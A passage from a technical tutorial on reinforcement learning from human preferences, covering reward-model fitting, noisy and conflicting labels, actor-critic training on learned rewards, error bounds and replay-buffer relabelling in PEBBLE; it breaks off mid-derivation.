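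Christiano and colleagues fit three reward models instead of one. They train each one on its own random sample of the answers, drawn with replacement. They normalise each model's rewards separately before averaging them, because otherwise a model whose rewards happened to be large would dominate the average. Averaging reduces errors specific to one model, and disagreement among the models can guide the choice of queries. Ibarz and colleagues went back to a single model, mainly because disagreement didn't help them choose better queries and the ensemble slowed down training.

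### Wrong and conflicting answers

In the Bradley-Terry model, errors become vanishingly rare as the difference grows. People sometimes press the wrong key however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that 10% of answers are random, and Ibarz and colleagues write the corrected probability as

$$\hat{P} = 0.9\,P_\psi + 0.05$$

The correction limits the effect of a single mistake. Suppose the model puts $\Delta$ at 10 and the oracle picks the other segment. The ordinary loss is about 10, and its gradient pushes hard to reverse the ranking. With the correction, the loss can't exceed $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3$, and the gradient is close to zero. The correction doesn't supply the missing maximum, because $\hat{P}$ still rises with $\Delta$, so regularisation is still necessary.

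The assumed rate is realistic. Ibarz and colleagues found mistakes in 5% to 10% of their human labels. When they added errors at those rates to synthetic labels, most games suffered little, but scores on Montezuma's Revenge fell significantly. Lee and colleagues got worse results in *B-Pref*, where both algorithms they tested often did badly when the synthetic oracle gave wrong answers, for example by flipping 10% of them. Their reward model had no information about the error rate, which may explain part of the difference, although the tasks also differed. Label smoothing, which replaces labels of 0 and 1 with less extreme values, didn't help.

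Disagreement between people is a different problem because it isn't random. If half the labellers want a robot to move fast and the other half want it to move carefully, a single reward model will score both styles about equally and satisfy neither group. In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) fit several reward models and learn how much weight to give each one for each trajectory. They report better predictions and more reliable policies than with single models on simulated walking and manipulation tasks. Using several models doesn't settle whose preferences the robot should follow when they conflict.

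Training on new answers can also damage what the model learned from old ones. In *FLoRA*, Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025) started with a robot arm that could already close a drawer, and used 200 synthetic comparisons to teach it to do so from the right. After ordinary refitting on the new answers alone, the model gave high rewards only in a narrow region, and the robot might push the table instead of the drawer. They preserved more of the original skill by freezing the old weights $\psi_0$ and learning a small correction $\psi_B\psi_A$, a product of two thin matrices with far fewer parameters. A loop that keeps its old answers in $\mathcal{D}$ and trains on all of them should be less prone to this forgetting.

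### From segments to single steps

Because the loss depends only on each segment's summed reward, a gradient update to a reward table raises the predicted reward of every step in the preferred segment equally, including irrelevant ones. Credit becomes more precise as answers accumulate. If a step appears equally often in winning and losing segments, the increases and decreases roughly cancel, while the reward for a step that appears mostly in winning segments keeps rising. With a neural network, each update also affects the predicted rewards of similar states.

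In the three-state example, suppose the agent next asks the oracle to compare two single steps, $c$ in M and $c$ in L, and the oracle calls it a tie. Their current rewards are 0.5 and −0.5, so the model predicted a probability of 0.73 that the oracle would prefer the first. A gradient step of size 1 moves the rewards to 0.27 and −0.27. As a result, $b$ in S, where the agent made a choice, now gets more of the credit for the M route.

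Moving credit along a route can leave the optimal policies unchanged, as it does in potential shaping. Potential shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward, where $\Phi$ is a function of the state that is zero at terminal states. These terms cancel along a trajectory except at its ends. Skalse and colleagues show that the added terms don't affect comparisons of complete trajectories from the starting state if $\Phi$ is equal across all starting states. The shaping can still affect how quickly the critic learns.

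Shorter segments allow more precise credit assignment, but they are harder to judge. Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons of longer segments were more informative per segment but less informative per frame. People needed some time just to understand a very short segment, so they chose the shortest length at which judging time began to grow in proportion to segment length.

They also tried giving the model the true total reward for each segment and training it to predict that number. On robot tasks, this worked much worse than comparisons, even though a total contains more information. They suspect the totals were hard to fit because the rewards varied so much in scale. On Atari, where they had clipped the rewards, neither method was consistently better.

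### Why accurate comparisons aren't enough

A reward model can predict comparisons well and still train a bad policy. The gamble above shows this for the sizes of rewards, but their timing can also cause it. A model may give the right total for a 25-step clip but assign the reward a few steps too early. Ibarz and colleagues found that their models matched the game score less well over short intervals than over long ones, and that agents could exploit this in games where the timing of a reward matters. A policy can also reach states unlike any in the labelled segments, and accuracy on held-out answers is weak evidence that the model rewards those states correctly.

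The answers may also express a different goal from the one the researchers intended. In Ibarz and colleagues' experiments with Pong and Breakout, the human labellers cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, so the fitted reward sometimes favoured dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, the labeller punished deaths, which the game's score doesn't, and the agent became passive.

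A reward model that predicts comparisons poorly can also train a good agent. On Enduro, the reward model's loss was more than four times the lowest possible value, the worst of the nine games. Points in this game build up continuously, so the synthetic oracle often preferred one of two almost identical clips, and the model couldn't reproduce those choices. But it learned that crashes are bad, and the agent trained on it played well. Accuracy on comparisons is therefore a poor guide to a reward model's usefulness, because it counts trivial and important pairs equally.

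One way to test a reward model is to train a policy on it and measure the policy's true reward. This takes a full training run, and the result also depends on the reinforcement learning algorithm. Kaufmann and colleagues describe an alternative, the EPIC distance, which compares two reward functions directly and ignores differences in scale and potential shaping. It only works in experiments where the true reward is known.

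### Do people judge by summed reward?

Knox and colleagues doubt the assumption behind the whole fit. In their grid world with −1 per step, one two-step segment heads straight for the goal and another walks away from it. Both sum to −2, so the Bradley-Terry model on summed rewards predicts a coin toss, but most people would surely choose the first. They propose that people judge by regret, meaning how much a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have certain outcomes and there is no discounting, the regret of a segment is

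$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r(s_t, a_t) + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

where $V^*$ is the value of a state under an optimal policy. The first segment has a regret of 0. The second has a regret of 4, because it used up two steps and ended two steps further away. The preference probability has the same logistic form as before, with the difference in regret in place of the difference in summed reward. When outcomes are random, regret is the sum of $-A^*(s_t, a_t)$, the negated advantages under the optimal policy. Under this definition, buying a losing lottery ticket and buying a winning one are equally bad decisions.

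To test this, the researchers collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people about a delivery van on a $10 \times 10$ grid. Always predicting 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 per answer. The summed-reward model had a loss of 0.62, and the regret model 0.57. When answers were few, reward functions fitted with the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often, but with enough answers both models led to near-optimal policies. This is decent evidence that people take into account where a segment starts and ends, but it comes from one small task, whose rewards the researchers had taught the participants beforehand. Instructions may also matter, since Christiano and colleagues told their labellers to judge only what happens in the clip, which pushes people towards summed reward.

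Regret is computationally demanding because it depends on $V^*$, which depends on the reward function that the agent is trying to fit. In principle, every update of $\psi$ requires solving the reinforcement learning problem again. Knox and colleagues avoided this with an approximation for rewards that are linear in known features. The regret model also assumes that the oracle can recognise optimal behaviour, which is doubtful for tasks that people don't understand well. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) points to contrastive preference learning, which avoids the repeated computation by learning a policy directly from the preferences. The same paper notes that summed reward remains attractive because it is simpler and a great deal of research builds on it.

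Using the wrong model may do less harm than one would expect. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) showed that if people really judge by regret, the standard fit learns an approximation of $A^*$, which the agent then uses as a reward. In every state, the best actions have $A^* = 0$ and all others are negative. The highest possible return is therefore 0, and a policy achieves it exactly when it always takes a best action, so the optimal policies are the same as under the true reward. Learning is also easy, because the immediate reward shows the agent which action is best. However, errors in the fit can make the values along a loop of states add up to more than zero, and the agent may then go round the loop forever.

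### Other kinds of answer

The same approach works for answers other than pairwise comparisons. Kaufmann and colleagues treat almost every kind of answer as a choice from a set of options, where each option stands for a behaviour and the probability of choosing it grows exponentially with that behaviour's return. A ranking is a choice among all possible orderings. A person who presses a robot's stop button chooses a trajectory that freezes at that moment over the one that would have continued. Ibarz and colleagues generated extra comparisons from demonstrations by assuming that the demonstration is always better than the agent's early attempts. This helped in three games where exploration is hard and hurt in Breakout, where the demonstrator played poorly. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) uses "good" or "bad" labels on single segments, all collected in advance. *ResponseRank*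 (2025) adds information about how strongly the oracle prefers one option, which could in principle supply the reward sizes that plain comparisons miss. However, in its control experiments with 4,000 synthetic training pairs, the gains in accuracy were small and mostly within the margin of error.

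## How do the critic and the policy learn from a reward that is itself learned?

Once the reward model $R_\psi$ can score any state and action, the agent trains on those scores as if they were ordinary rewards. $R_\psi$ stays fixed between its own updates, so the second half of each pass is a standard reinforcement learning problem. An actor-critic algorithm solves it by alternating between policy evaluation, which updates the critic, and policy improvement, which updates the actor.

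### The two losses in soft actor-critic

PEBBLE and several later systems use soft actor-critic (SAC) for this. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) introduced the algorithm in *Soft Actor-Critic* and revised it later that year in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*. To train the critic, the agent draws transitions from $\mathcal{B}$ and gets the reward $R_\psi(s,a)$ for each. It also samples an action $a'$ that the current policy would take in the next state $s'$. Together these give a target for the critic:

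$$q = R_\psi(s,a) + \gamma\big(Q_{\bar\varphi}(s',a') - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(a' \mid s')\big)$$

The critic then minimises the squared distance to the target:

$$L(\varphi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{B}}\Big[\big(Q_\varphi(s,a) - q\big)^2\Big]$$

Part of the target is the critic's own estimate of what happens after $s'$, which is called bootstrapping. If the step ends the episode, the target is just $R_\psi(s,a)$. The old transition supplies only $s$, $a$ and $s'$, and the current policy chooses the next action $a'$. The critic can therefore learn about the current policy from data that earlier policies produced.

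Bootstrapping can make training unstable, because every change to the critic also changes its targets. SAC therefore computes the targets with a target network $\bar\varphi$, a copy of the critic that slowly follows $\varphi$. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), a method for coping with wrong answers, uses a setting that moves the copy 0.5% of the way towards the current critic at each update. At that rate, the copy takes about 140 updates to close half the gap.

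The term $-\alpha \log \pi_\theta(a' \mid s')$ is a bonus for acting unpredictably. Its average over the policy's actions is $\alpha$ times the policy's entropy. The entropy is 0 if the policy always picks the same action and about 0.69 if it picks between two actions with equal probability. The temperature $\alpha$ sets how much reward a unit of entropy is worth. The bonus keeps the agent exploring and makes the policy give equal probability to equally good actions.

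The actor minimises

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{B},\, a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\alpha \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) - Q_\varphi(s,a)\big]$$

which favours actions with high estimates, minus a penalty for becoming too predictable. When actions are continuous, such as the torques on a robot's joints, the algorithm calculates how $Q_\varphi$ would change if the action changed slightly, and adjusts the policy in the direction that raises it. $R_\psi$ doesn't appear in this loss, so the actor depends on the critic for all its information about the reward.

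That makes the critic's mistakes harmful, because an actor trained to maximize the critic's estimates will often find actions that the critic overestimates. SAC reduces this problem by training two critics and using the smaller of their estimates in both losses. Haarnoja and colleagues could train even a simulated humanoid with 21 dimensions of control using one critic, but two made learning much faster. *SACn* (2025) describes the algorithm as using five networks: the policy, two critics and a target network for each. PEBBLE's three reward models bring the total to eight. Taking the smaller estimate helps against errors that only one critic makes, but not against an error in $R_\psi$, which enters both critics' targets.

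SAC needed few changes to work with a learned reward. In PEBBLE, Lee and colleagues kept all of its original hyperparameters. This is consistent with *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which notes that SAC often works with default hyperparameter values.

Haarnoja and colleagues also prove that, with a finite number of actions, alternating exact evaluation and exact improvement converges to the best policy that the actor can represent. With a learned reward, that policy is best according to $R_\psi$ and the entropy bonus, but the oracle may prefer a different one. In practice, training takes only one or a few gradient steps on each loss before switching, so the proof doesn't strictly apply.

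### From fitted rewards to a new policy

In the three-state example, one gradient step on the reward model gave a reward of 0.5 to $b$ in S and $c$ in M, and −0.5 to $a$ in S and $c$ in L. Without the entropy term, a fully trained critic has these values:

$$Q(M,c) = 0.5, \qquad Q(S,b) = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1$$

$$Q(L,c) = -0.5, \qquad Q(S,a) = -0.5 - 0.5 = -1$$

The policy still picks $a$ and $b$ with probability 1/2 each, so $V(S) = 0$, and the advantage is $+1$ for $b$ and $-1$ for $a$.

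Suppose the policy is a softmax over two numbers, the logits $z_a$ and $z_b$, both initially 0. The probability of $b$ is $e^{z_b}/(e^{z_a}+e^{z_b})$, and the expected return changes with $z_b$ at the rate

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_b} = \pi(b \mid S)\, A(S,b) = 0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$$

The rate for $z_a$ is −0.5. A gradient step of size 1 moves the logits to 0.5 and −0.5, which raises the probability of $b$ from 0.5 to $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$. A second step raises it to about 0.86.

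The policy changes faster when the rewards are larger. If the reward model had trained on the same single answer for 100 steps, its rewards would be ±1.5, and the first policy step would raise the probability of $b$ to 0.95. If the agent first normalised the rewards to ±0.05, the first step would raise that probability only to 0.525.

With the entropy term, the scale also affects where the policy ends up. The policy that minimises SAC's actor loss in S picks $b$ with probability

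$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(Q(S,b)-Q(S,a))/\alpha}}$$

At $\alpha = 1$ this is 0.88 for rewards of ±0.5, but only 0.55 for rewards of ±0.05. The revised version of SAC compensates by adjusting $\alpha$ during training. The designer chooses a target for the policy's average entropy, and the algorithm raises $\alpha$ when the policy is too predictable and lowers it when the policy is too random. If all rewards shrink by a factor of ten, $\alpha$ can shrink by the same factor and leave the policy unchanged. This is especially useful in RLHF, where the oracle's answers don't fix the scale of the rewards.

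### Learning from advantages in A2C and PPO

On-policy algorithms such as A2C and PPO usually have a simpler critic, $V_\varphi(s)$, which predicts the return from a state without considering each action separately. After each step, they compare this prediction with the reward that the step earned and the prediction for the next state:

$$e_t = R_\psi(s_t,a_t) + \gamma V_\varphi(s_{t+1}) - V_\varphi(s_t)$$

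A positive $e_t$ means the step went better than the critic predicted. Generalised advantage estimation, which Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues (2026) describe in *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms*, adds up these errors over the following steps:

$$\hat{A}_t = e_t + \gamma\lambda\, e_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2 e_{t+2} + \ldots$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the advantage estimate uses one learned reward and relies on the critic for everything after it. Raising $\lambda$ to 1 includes every reward up to the end of the recorded stretch, so the estimate depends less on the critic and more on chance. In Christiano and colleagues' A2C system, each stretch was five steps long, so an advantage contained at most five learned rewards.

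The actor then follows the gradient $\hat{A}_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, which makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. PPO reuses each batch for several updates and limits how far they can move the policy.

Subtracting the baseline $V_\varphi$ matters here because comparisons determine the reward only up to an added constant. Suppose the reward model in our example had added 5 to every step, so that the routes were worth 11 and 9. Without a baseline, a single run through M would change $z_b$ by $+5.5$ and a single run through L would change it by $-4.5$. The average is the correct 0.5, but individual updates are mostly noise. A baseline of $V(S) = 10$ turns the returns into advantages of $+1$ and $-1$, so either run changes $z_b$ by exactly 0.5. Some language-model systems replace the critic with another baseline, such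 as the average score of several responses.

Because $R_\psi$ appears in the advantage, the actor responds to a new reward model sooner than in SAC, at its next update.

SAC wouldn't get the same benefit from a baseline because, as Kleuker and colleagues point out, subtracting a quantity that depends only on the state leaves its policy gradient unchanged. They tested changes to the critic in about 27,000 training runs on 14 tasks. Learning advantages instead of $Q$-values didn't improve results, but training the critic on replayed segments, with targets that combine several steps of reward, clearly improved them on continuous control tasks. This version had the highest peak score on five of the seven continuous tasks. In our example, a two-step target would include both rewards on the M route, so the estimate for $b$ could reach its full value of 1 at the critic's first update. With one-step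 targets, it would reach 0.5 at the first update and 1 at the second. Kleuker and colleagues' experiments used true rewards, so they don't show whether the gain would remain when every reward in the target may be wrong.

### DQN without a separate actor

DQN combines evaluation and improvement in one target:

$$q = R_\psi(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\bar\varphi}(s',a')$$

The critic's target assumes that the agent will take the best available action from $s'$ onwards, instead of sampling $a'$ from a policy. The critic therefore estimates the value of the best policy under $R_\psi$, whatever policy collected the data. The agent's choice depends only on which estimate is higher, so estimates of 0.1 for $b$ and −0.1 for $a$ lead to the same choice as 1 and −1. But even a tiny reward error reverses that choice if it changes which estimate is higher.

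The highest-valued action is easy to find among a few joystick positions, but a robot's torques can take infinitely many values. This is a common reason for training a separate actor on robot tasks.

| | SAC | A2C, PPO | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the critic estimates | $Q$ of the current policy | $V$ of the current policy | $Q$ of the best policy |
| Where $R_\psi$ enters | critic's target | critic's target and advantages | critic's target |
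| How behaviour changes | actor moves towards higher $Q_\varphi$ | actor moves towards positive advantages | agent picks the highest $Q_\varphi$ |
| Training data | all of $\mathcal{B}$ | latest steps | all of $\mathcal{B}$ |

### How reward errors add up

The critic predicts a long sum of rewards, so small errors in $R_\psi$ can become large errors in $Q$. Suppose that $R_\psi$ differs from the true reward $R$ by at most $\delta$ at every state and action, once we have matched their scales. Let $Q_\psi$ and $Q_R$ be the exact values of the same policy under the two reward functions. Subtracting their Bellman equations gives

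$$Q_\psi(s,a) - Q_R(s,a) = R_\psi(s,a) - R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[Q_\psi(s',a') - Q_R(s',a')\big]$$

Call the largest gap between the two value functions $m$. The difference in rewards is at most $\delta$, and the last term is at most $\gamma m$. So $m \le \delta + \gamma m$, which means

$$m \le \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\delta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the critic's target values can be wrong by up to 10. The error reaches 10 if the reward model overestimates the reward at every step by 0.1 in a task that never ends, but this is harmless because it raises the value of every action equally. Errors are dangerous when one action leads to states with overestimated rewards and another leads to states with underestimated ones. The two actions' values can then be wrong by 10 in opposite directions, so the worse action can look better even if its true value is almost 20 lower.

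An error of 10 can matter a lot to the actor because it compares actions in the same state, and their $Q$-values are often close. This is true even though $Q$-values overall can range from −100 to 100 if rewards lie between −1 and 1. If a clumsy move reduces the reward by 1 and the robot then recovers, the move's advantage is only about −1.

The worst case requires all the errors to have the same sign. If each step had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the errors would mostly cancel, and their discounted sum would have a standard deviation of only about 0.7. Real errors probably cancel less, because a neural network tends to make similar errors in similar states and the actor moves towards states whose predicted rewards are too high.

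We can't realistically guarantee that a reward model is within $\delta$ of the true reward everywhere, since some states are unlike anything the oracle has judged. Cheng and colleagues prove a version of the bound that needs only the average error to be small. If the average of $|R_\psi - R|$ over the states and actions that the current policy visits is at most $\delta$, then the average of $|Q_\psi - Q_R|$ over the same visits is at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$.

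The proof assumes, without saying so, that the state and action one step later are another draw from the same visitation distribution. This is correct for a process with stable long-run frequencies. The bound also holds if all visits in an episode count equally, because the later steps are part of the same episode. But it can fail if a visit at step $t$ has a weight of $\gamma^t$, as theorists often choose. Suppose every run passes through the same sequence of states without repeating any, and the reward model is wrong only at the 200th step. That error affects the values of all 200 steps up to that point, and with this weighting the average error in $Q$ is 200 times the average reward error. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the theorem's bound is only 100 times the average reward error.

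A more practical weakness is that errors on actions the policy rarely takes barely affect the average. If an action makes up one in a thousand visits, an error of 100 in its value adds only 0.1 to the average. But the actor still uses that value to update the policy. If the update makes an overestimated action more likely, the visitation distribution changes and the old $\delta$ no longer applies.

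Experiments confirm that errors in the answers affect the policy. In Cheng and colleagues' tests on Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, PEBBLE averaged a return of 749 when the oracle gave 500 answers and flipped 10% of them. With 1,000 answers and 30% flipped, the average return fell to 431. They argue that a critic trained on a biased reward model guides the actor poorly and can make it lose skills from the earlier exploration phase.

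### Does the critic copy the reward model's mistakes?

Both bounds compare exact value functions, while a trained critic adds errors of its own:

$$|Q_\varphi - Q_R| \le |Q_\varphi - Q_\psi| + |Q_\psi - Q_R|$$

Training the critic for longer can reduce only the first term on the right. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the resulting risk as confirmation bias, in which the critic overfits to targets that come from another learned model. SAC's losses don't compare the critic with the oracle's answers, so a critic that fits its targets well will reproduce the errors in $R_\psi$.

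Liu, Bai and colleagues (2022) add such a check in *Meta-Reward-Net*. They wanted to get more out of a small number of answers, and their idea is to adjust the reward model so that a critic trained on it also predicts the oracle's preferences. They score each segment by the critic's estimate for its first state and action:

$$P_\varphi(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp Q_\varphi(s^1_0,a^1_0)}{\exp Q_\varphi(s^1_0,a^1_0) + \exp Q_\varphi(s^2_0,a^2_0)}$$

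The method builds on PEBBLE and adds an extra update to the reward model every 1,000 to 10,000 steps, depending on the task:

1. Copy the critic and train the copy for one gradient step on a batch from $\mathcal{B}$, with rewards from $R_\psi$.
2. Measure how well the copy predicts the answers in $\mathcal{D}$, using the formula above and the usual cross-entropy loss.
3. Differentiate this loss back through the copy's training step to find how each reward in the batch affected it, and update $\psi$ to reduce the loss.
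4. Discard the copy, then train the real critic and actor with the new rewards.

Raising the reward for a transition raises the copy's estimate there and in similar situations. If the higher estimates help the copy predict the oracle's answers, step 3 raises the reward. The reward model also keeps training on the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, which fits it directly to the oracle's answers.

Using $Q$ to score a segment is a rough approximation. $Q$ covers everything the current policy would do after the first action, including what happens after the segment ends. With $\gamma = 0.99$, 50-step segments and a constant reward in a long episode, about 60% of the value comes from after the segment ends. Two segments that start with the same state and action also get the same score, however differently they continue. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish good actions from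 bad ones within a trajectory.

The tests of Meta-Reward-Net covered six robot manipulation tasks and three locomotion tasks. A synthetic oracle that made no mistakes gave between 100 and 10,000 answers per task. Meta-Reward-Net did better than PEBBLE and two other preference-based methods when answers were scarce, but SAC with the true reward remained ahead. On the two tasks tested with different numbers of answers, from 100 to 2,000, the gap narrowed as the number increased.

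The evidence that a more accurate critic explains the gain is less clear. On Walker, the mean squared error of the critic's estimates was 0.12 for PEBBLE, 0.10 for Meta-Reward-Net and 0.07 for SAC with the true reward. On Door Open, a manipulation task, the errors were 0.52, 0.48 and 0.45. The differences between PEBBLE and Meta-Reward-Net are no larger than the spread between runs. SAC's error with the true reward also suggests that much of the error in the other two methods does not come from learning the reward.

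Cheng and colleagues later compared the methods using both perfect and faulty oracles. The table shows average returns for Walker and Quadruped, and success rates in percent for Button Press and Hammer. The columns for faulty oracles average results over five error rates of up to 30%.

| Task | PEBBLE, perfect | Meta-Reward-Net, perfect | PEBBLE, faulty | Meta-Reward-Net, faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
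| Walker | 877 | 914 | 692 | 537 |
| Quadruped | 620 | 683 | 209 | 140 |
| Button Press | 100 | 100 | 50 | 43 |
| Hammer | 37 | 67 | 26 | 6 |

With perfect answers, Meta-Reward-Net was ahead or level on all four tasks. With faulty answers, it was behind on all four and on two other tasks that the researchers tested only with faulty answers. Results varied widely between runs, so any single comparison is weak evidence, but the reversal is consistent. This is probably because the method uses each answer twice, once to fit the reward model directly and once through the critic, so a wrong answer can do damage both ways. Cheng and colleagues saw the same pattern in other methods that try to get more out of each answer, and concluded that these methods rely too heavily on the answers being right.

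## What happens to the replay buffer and the critic when the reward model changes?

Reinforcement learning algorithms assume that the reward function stays fixed during training. In RLHF the reward is non-stationary because each pass refits $R_\psi$. After a refit, any rewards stored in $\mathcal{B}$ are out of date, and so are the critic and the policy. The stored rewards are the easiest to fix.

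### Stale rewards

A stale reward is a stored reward that an earlier reward model computed. In the three-state example, the agent took action $c$ in M during its random runs, when $R_\psi$ was 0 everywhere. Suppose it stored that reward, then took the same action after the first refit and stored 0.5. The action ends the episode, so the critic's target is just the reward, and the critic minimises

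$$(q-0)^2 + (q-0.5)^2$$

The minimum is at $q = 0.25$, a value that neither reward model assigned. The stored rewards for $b$ in S have the same problem, so the critic's estimate for $b$ is $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$ instead of 1.

Here the mixture halves every value, so the agent still prefers the M route but learns more slowly. The harm is greater when some actions have a larger share of stale rewards than others. Suppose an early model gives $c$ a reward of 0.2 in L and 0.4 in M, and a later one gives 1 and 2. Both models favour M. But if the agent has recently gone mostly through L, 80% of the M records may be old and 80% of the L records new. The averages are then 0.72 for M and 0.84 for L, so the critic wrongly ranks L above M.

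A large replay buffer can hold rewards from many versions of the reward model. Ibarz and colleagues refit their reward model every 100,000 steps and keep a million transitions. If they stored rewards with the transitions, all of them would be stale just after a refit, and nine tenths would still be stale just before the next one.

### Discard, relabel or recompute

One option is to train only on new data, as Christiano and colleagues did with their on-policy methods. Their A2C agents use each batch once and discard it, so almost every reward comes from the current reward model. But every update then needs new experience, which is easy to collect in a fast simulator but hard to collect on a real robot.

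A policy that puts nearly all its probability on one action learns slowly from a change in reward, even with fresh data. Suppose the policy in our example picks $b$ with probability 0.99, and new answers then reverse the rewards, so that $a$ is worth 1 and $b$ is worth −1. The gradient on the logit for $a$ is $\pi(a \mid S)\,A(S,a) = 0.01 \times 1.98 \approx 0.02$. If the two actions were equally likely, it would be 0.5, or 25 times as large. Christiano and colleagues adjusted only one reinforcement learning setting, TRPO's entropy bonus, because they expected the algorithm to explore too little under a changing reward.

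PEBBLE keeps the old data and relabels it. After each session with the oracle, it refits the reward model and replaces every stored reward with the updated model's output. The agent labels new transitions with the current model's reward when it stores them.

Ibarz and colleagues store each transition in the replay buffer as an observation, an action, a discount and the next observation, without a reward. The reward model computes the rewards when the agent samples a batch. As long as the reward model stays fixed between refits, the critic gets the same rewards as it would with relabelling.

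Relabelling evaluates the reward model once per stored transition at each refit, while computing rewards on demand evaluates it once per sampled transition, so which takes less computation depends on the settings. PEBBLE's walking tasks use batches of 1,024 and a refit every 20,000 steps. With one update per step, computing on demand would take about 20 million evaluations between refits. At the tenth and last session for the simpler robots, the buffer holds only about 200,000 transitions, so relabelling takes about a hundredth as many evaluations. Ibarz and colleagues sample 25,000 batches of 32 between refits, or 800,000 transitions, and their full buffer holds a million, so the two methods take similar numbers of evaluations. Computing on demand also suits an asynchronous loop, where the reward model may change too often for the agent to relabel everything each time.

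| | Discard old data | Relabel the buffer | Compute when sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used by | Christiano and colleagues | Lee and colleagues (PEBBLE) | Ibarz and colleagues |
| Reward evaluations | one per new step | one per stored transition at each refit | one per sampled transition |
| Main cost | more experience | a pause at each refit | extra work in every update |
| Still out of date after a refit | critic, policy | critic, policy | critic, policy, replay priorities |

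In Ibarz and colleagues' design, the replay priorities in the last row are not updated when the reward model changes. Their agent samples a transition more often if the critic's error on it was large, but it calculates that error only when it adds or samples the transition. So a transition whose reward has just changed a lot keeps its old priority until the agent samples it again. Even under uniform sampling, a pass of 800,000 draws from a million transitions would miss about 45% of them.

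The generic algorithm of Kaufmann and colleagues also implies that rewards come from the current reward model. In each pass, the pseudocode updates $\psi$ before it uses $\mathcal{B}$ and $R_\psi$ to update the actor and the critic. Those two updates wouldn't need $R_\psi$ if they used stored rewards. The pseudocode doesn't specify whether to relabel the buffer or compute rewards on demand.

### PEBBLE

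Lee and colleagues designed PEBBLE to reduce the number of questions a person has to answer. They argued that on-policy training wastes experience, and that relabelling would make off-policy training stable enough to use instead.

PEBBLE starts with an exploration phase of 10,000 steps, in which the agent tries to maximise the entropy of the states it visits, $-\mathbb{E}[\log p(s)]$. The agent can't compute $p(s)$ directly, so it uses a reward based on distance:

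$$r^{\text{int}}(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{k} \rVert$$

Here $s^k$ is the $k$-th nearest neighbour of $s$ among the states in the buffer. A state far from everything the agent has seen earns a high reward. The agent divides this reward by a running estimate of the reward's standard deviation and trains on the result with SAC.

The oracle then compares pairs of segments, each 50 steps long on the walking tasks and 10 on the manipulation tasks. Three reward models learn from the answers, the agent relabels the buffer, and SAC continues with the new rewards. Relabelling matters especially at the first session, because the rewards stored until then measure novelty, and a critic trained on them would keep sending the agent towards unfamiliar states. After relabelling, the agent can use these transitions to learn the task.

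The main experiments used a synthetic oracle without errors and ten runs per setting. On Cheetah, Walker and Quadruped, PEBBLE with 1,400 queries performed as well as SAC trained on the true reward. The baseline, Preference PPO, is a version of Christiano and colleagues' method that uses PPO, and it didn't match PPO trained on the true reward even with 2,100 queries. On six robot manipulation tasks, PEBBLE matched SAC's success rate and beat Preference PPO, but with much larger budgets of 2,500 to 50,000 queries.

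This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replay, because the two systems also differ in exploration and in how they choose queries. Preference PPO improved on Quadruped and Walker when Lee and colleagues added the exploration phase to it. Later, in *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues gave both systems the same exploration phase and method of choosing queries. PEBBLE still did better in most environments, with the largest gains on manipulation. That is good evidence for the off-policy system as a whole, but it doesn't isolate replay either, because SAC and PPO differ in more than the data they reuse.

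An ablation on Quadruped with 1,400 queries tests relabelling directly by adding PEBBLE's components step by step. Relabelling improved performance significantly, and exploration improved it further. The result is plausible given the arithmetic above, but it covers only one task, with a perfect oracle.

Lee and colleagues also answered queries themselves, using one-second clips and spending at most an hour on each behaviour. With 50 queries each, they taught a cart to swing a pole and Hopper to do a backflip, and with 200 they taught Quadruped to wave a front leg. Christiano and colleagues had used 900 comparisons for their backflip, but nobody has compared the two backflips directly. In another test, a Walker trained on the benchmark's hand-written reward got the maximum score while walking on one leg. After 200 human queries, an agent learned to walk on both. These demonstrations show what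 is possible, but they are weak evidence of how an ordinary user would do, because the people giving feedback knew the system well and the results were judged from videos.

PEBBLE's approach is still common. *PRIMT* (2025), which gets feedback from foundation models, relabels the whole buffer whenever the reward model changes. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), which learns from ratings, follows PEBBLE's SAC implementation in its online experiments. *PrefO2O* (2026), which transfers preferences from one task to another, trains its policy with standard SAC updates, as PEBBLE does. In *PrefO2O*, the reward for a step depends on the most recent $H$ states and actions, so relabeling such rewards would require keeping the transitions in order.

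Because relabelling replaces every reward, the transitions can even come from a different task. In *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), some experiments start with 50,000 transitions that partly trained policies collected while learning another task with the same robot. The recorded movements are still valid for the new task because only the reward differs.

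### The critic lags behind

Relabelling changes the critic's training data but not its weights, which still encode values under the old reward. The target network $Q_{\bar\varphi}$ also encodes these old values, and it supplies part of every new target. The critic therefore keeps learning partly from the old reward, even after every reward in the buffer has been relabelled.

A simple case shows how long this can last. Suppose a task never ends and a refit raises the reward of every step by 0.1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, every value should rise by 10. Let the critic fit its targets perfectly at each update, and let the target network move a fraction $\tau$ of the way towards the critic:

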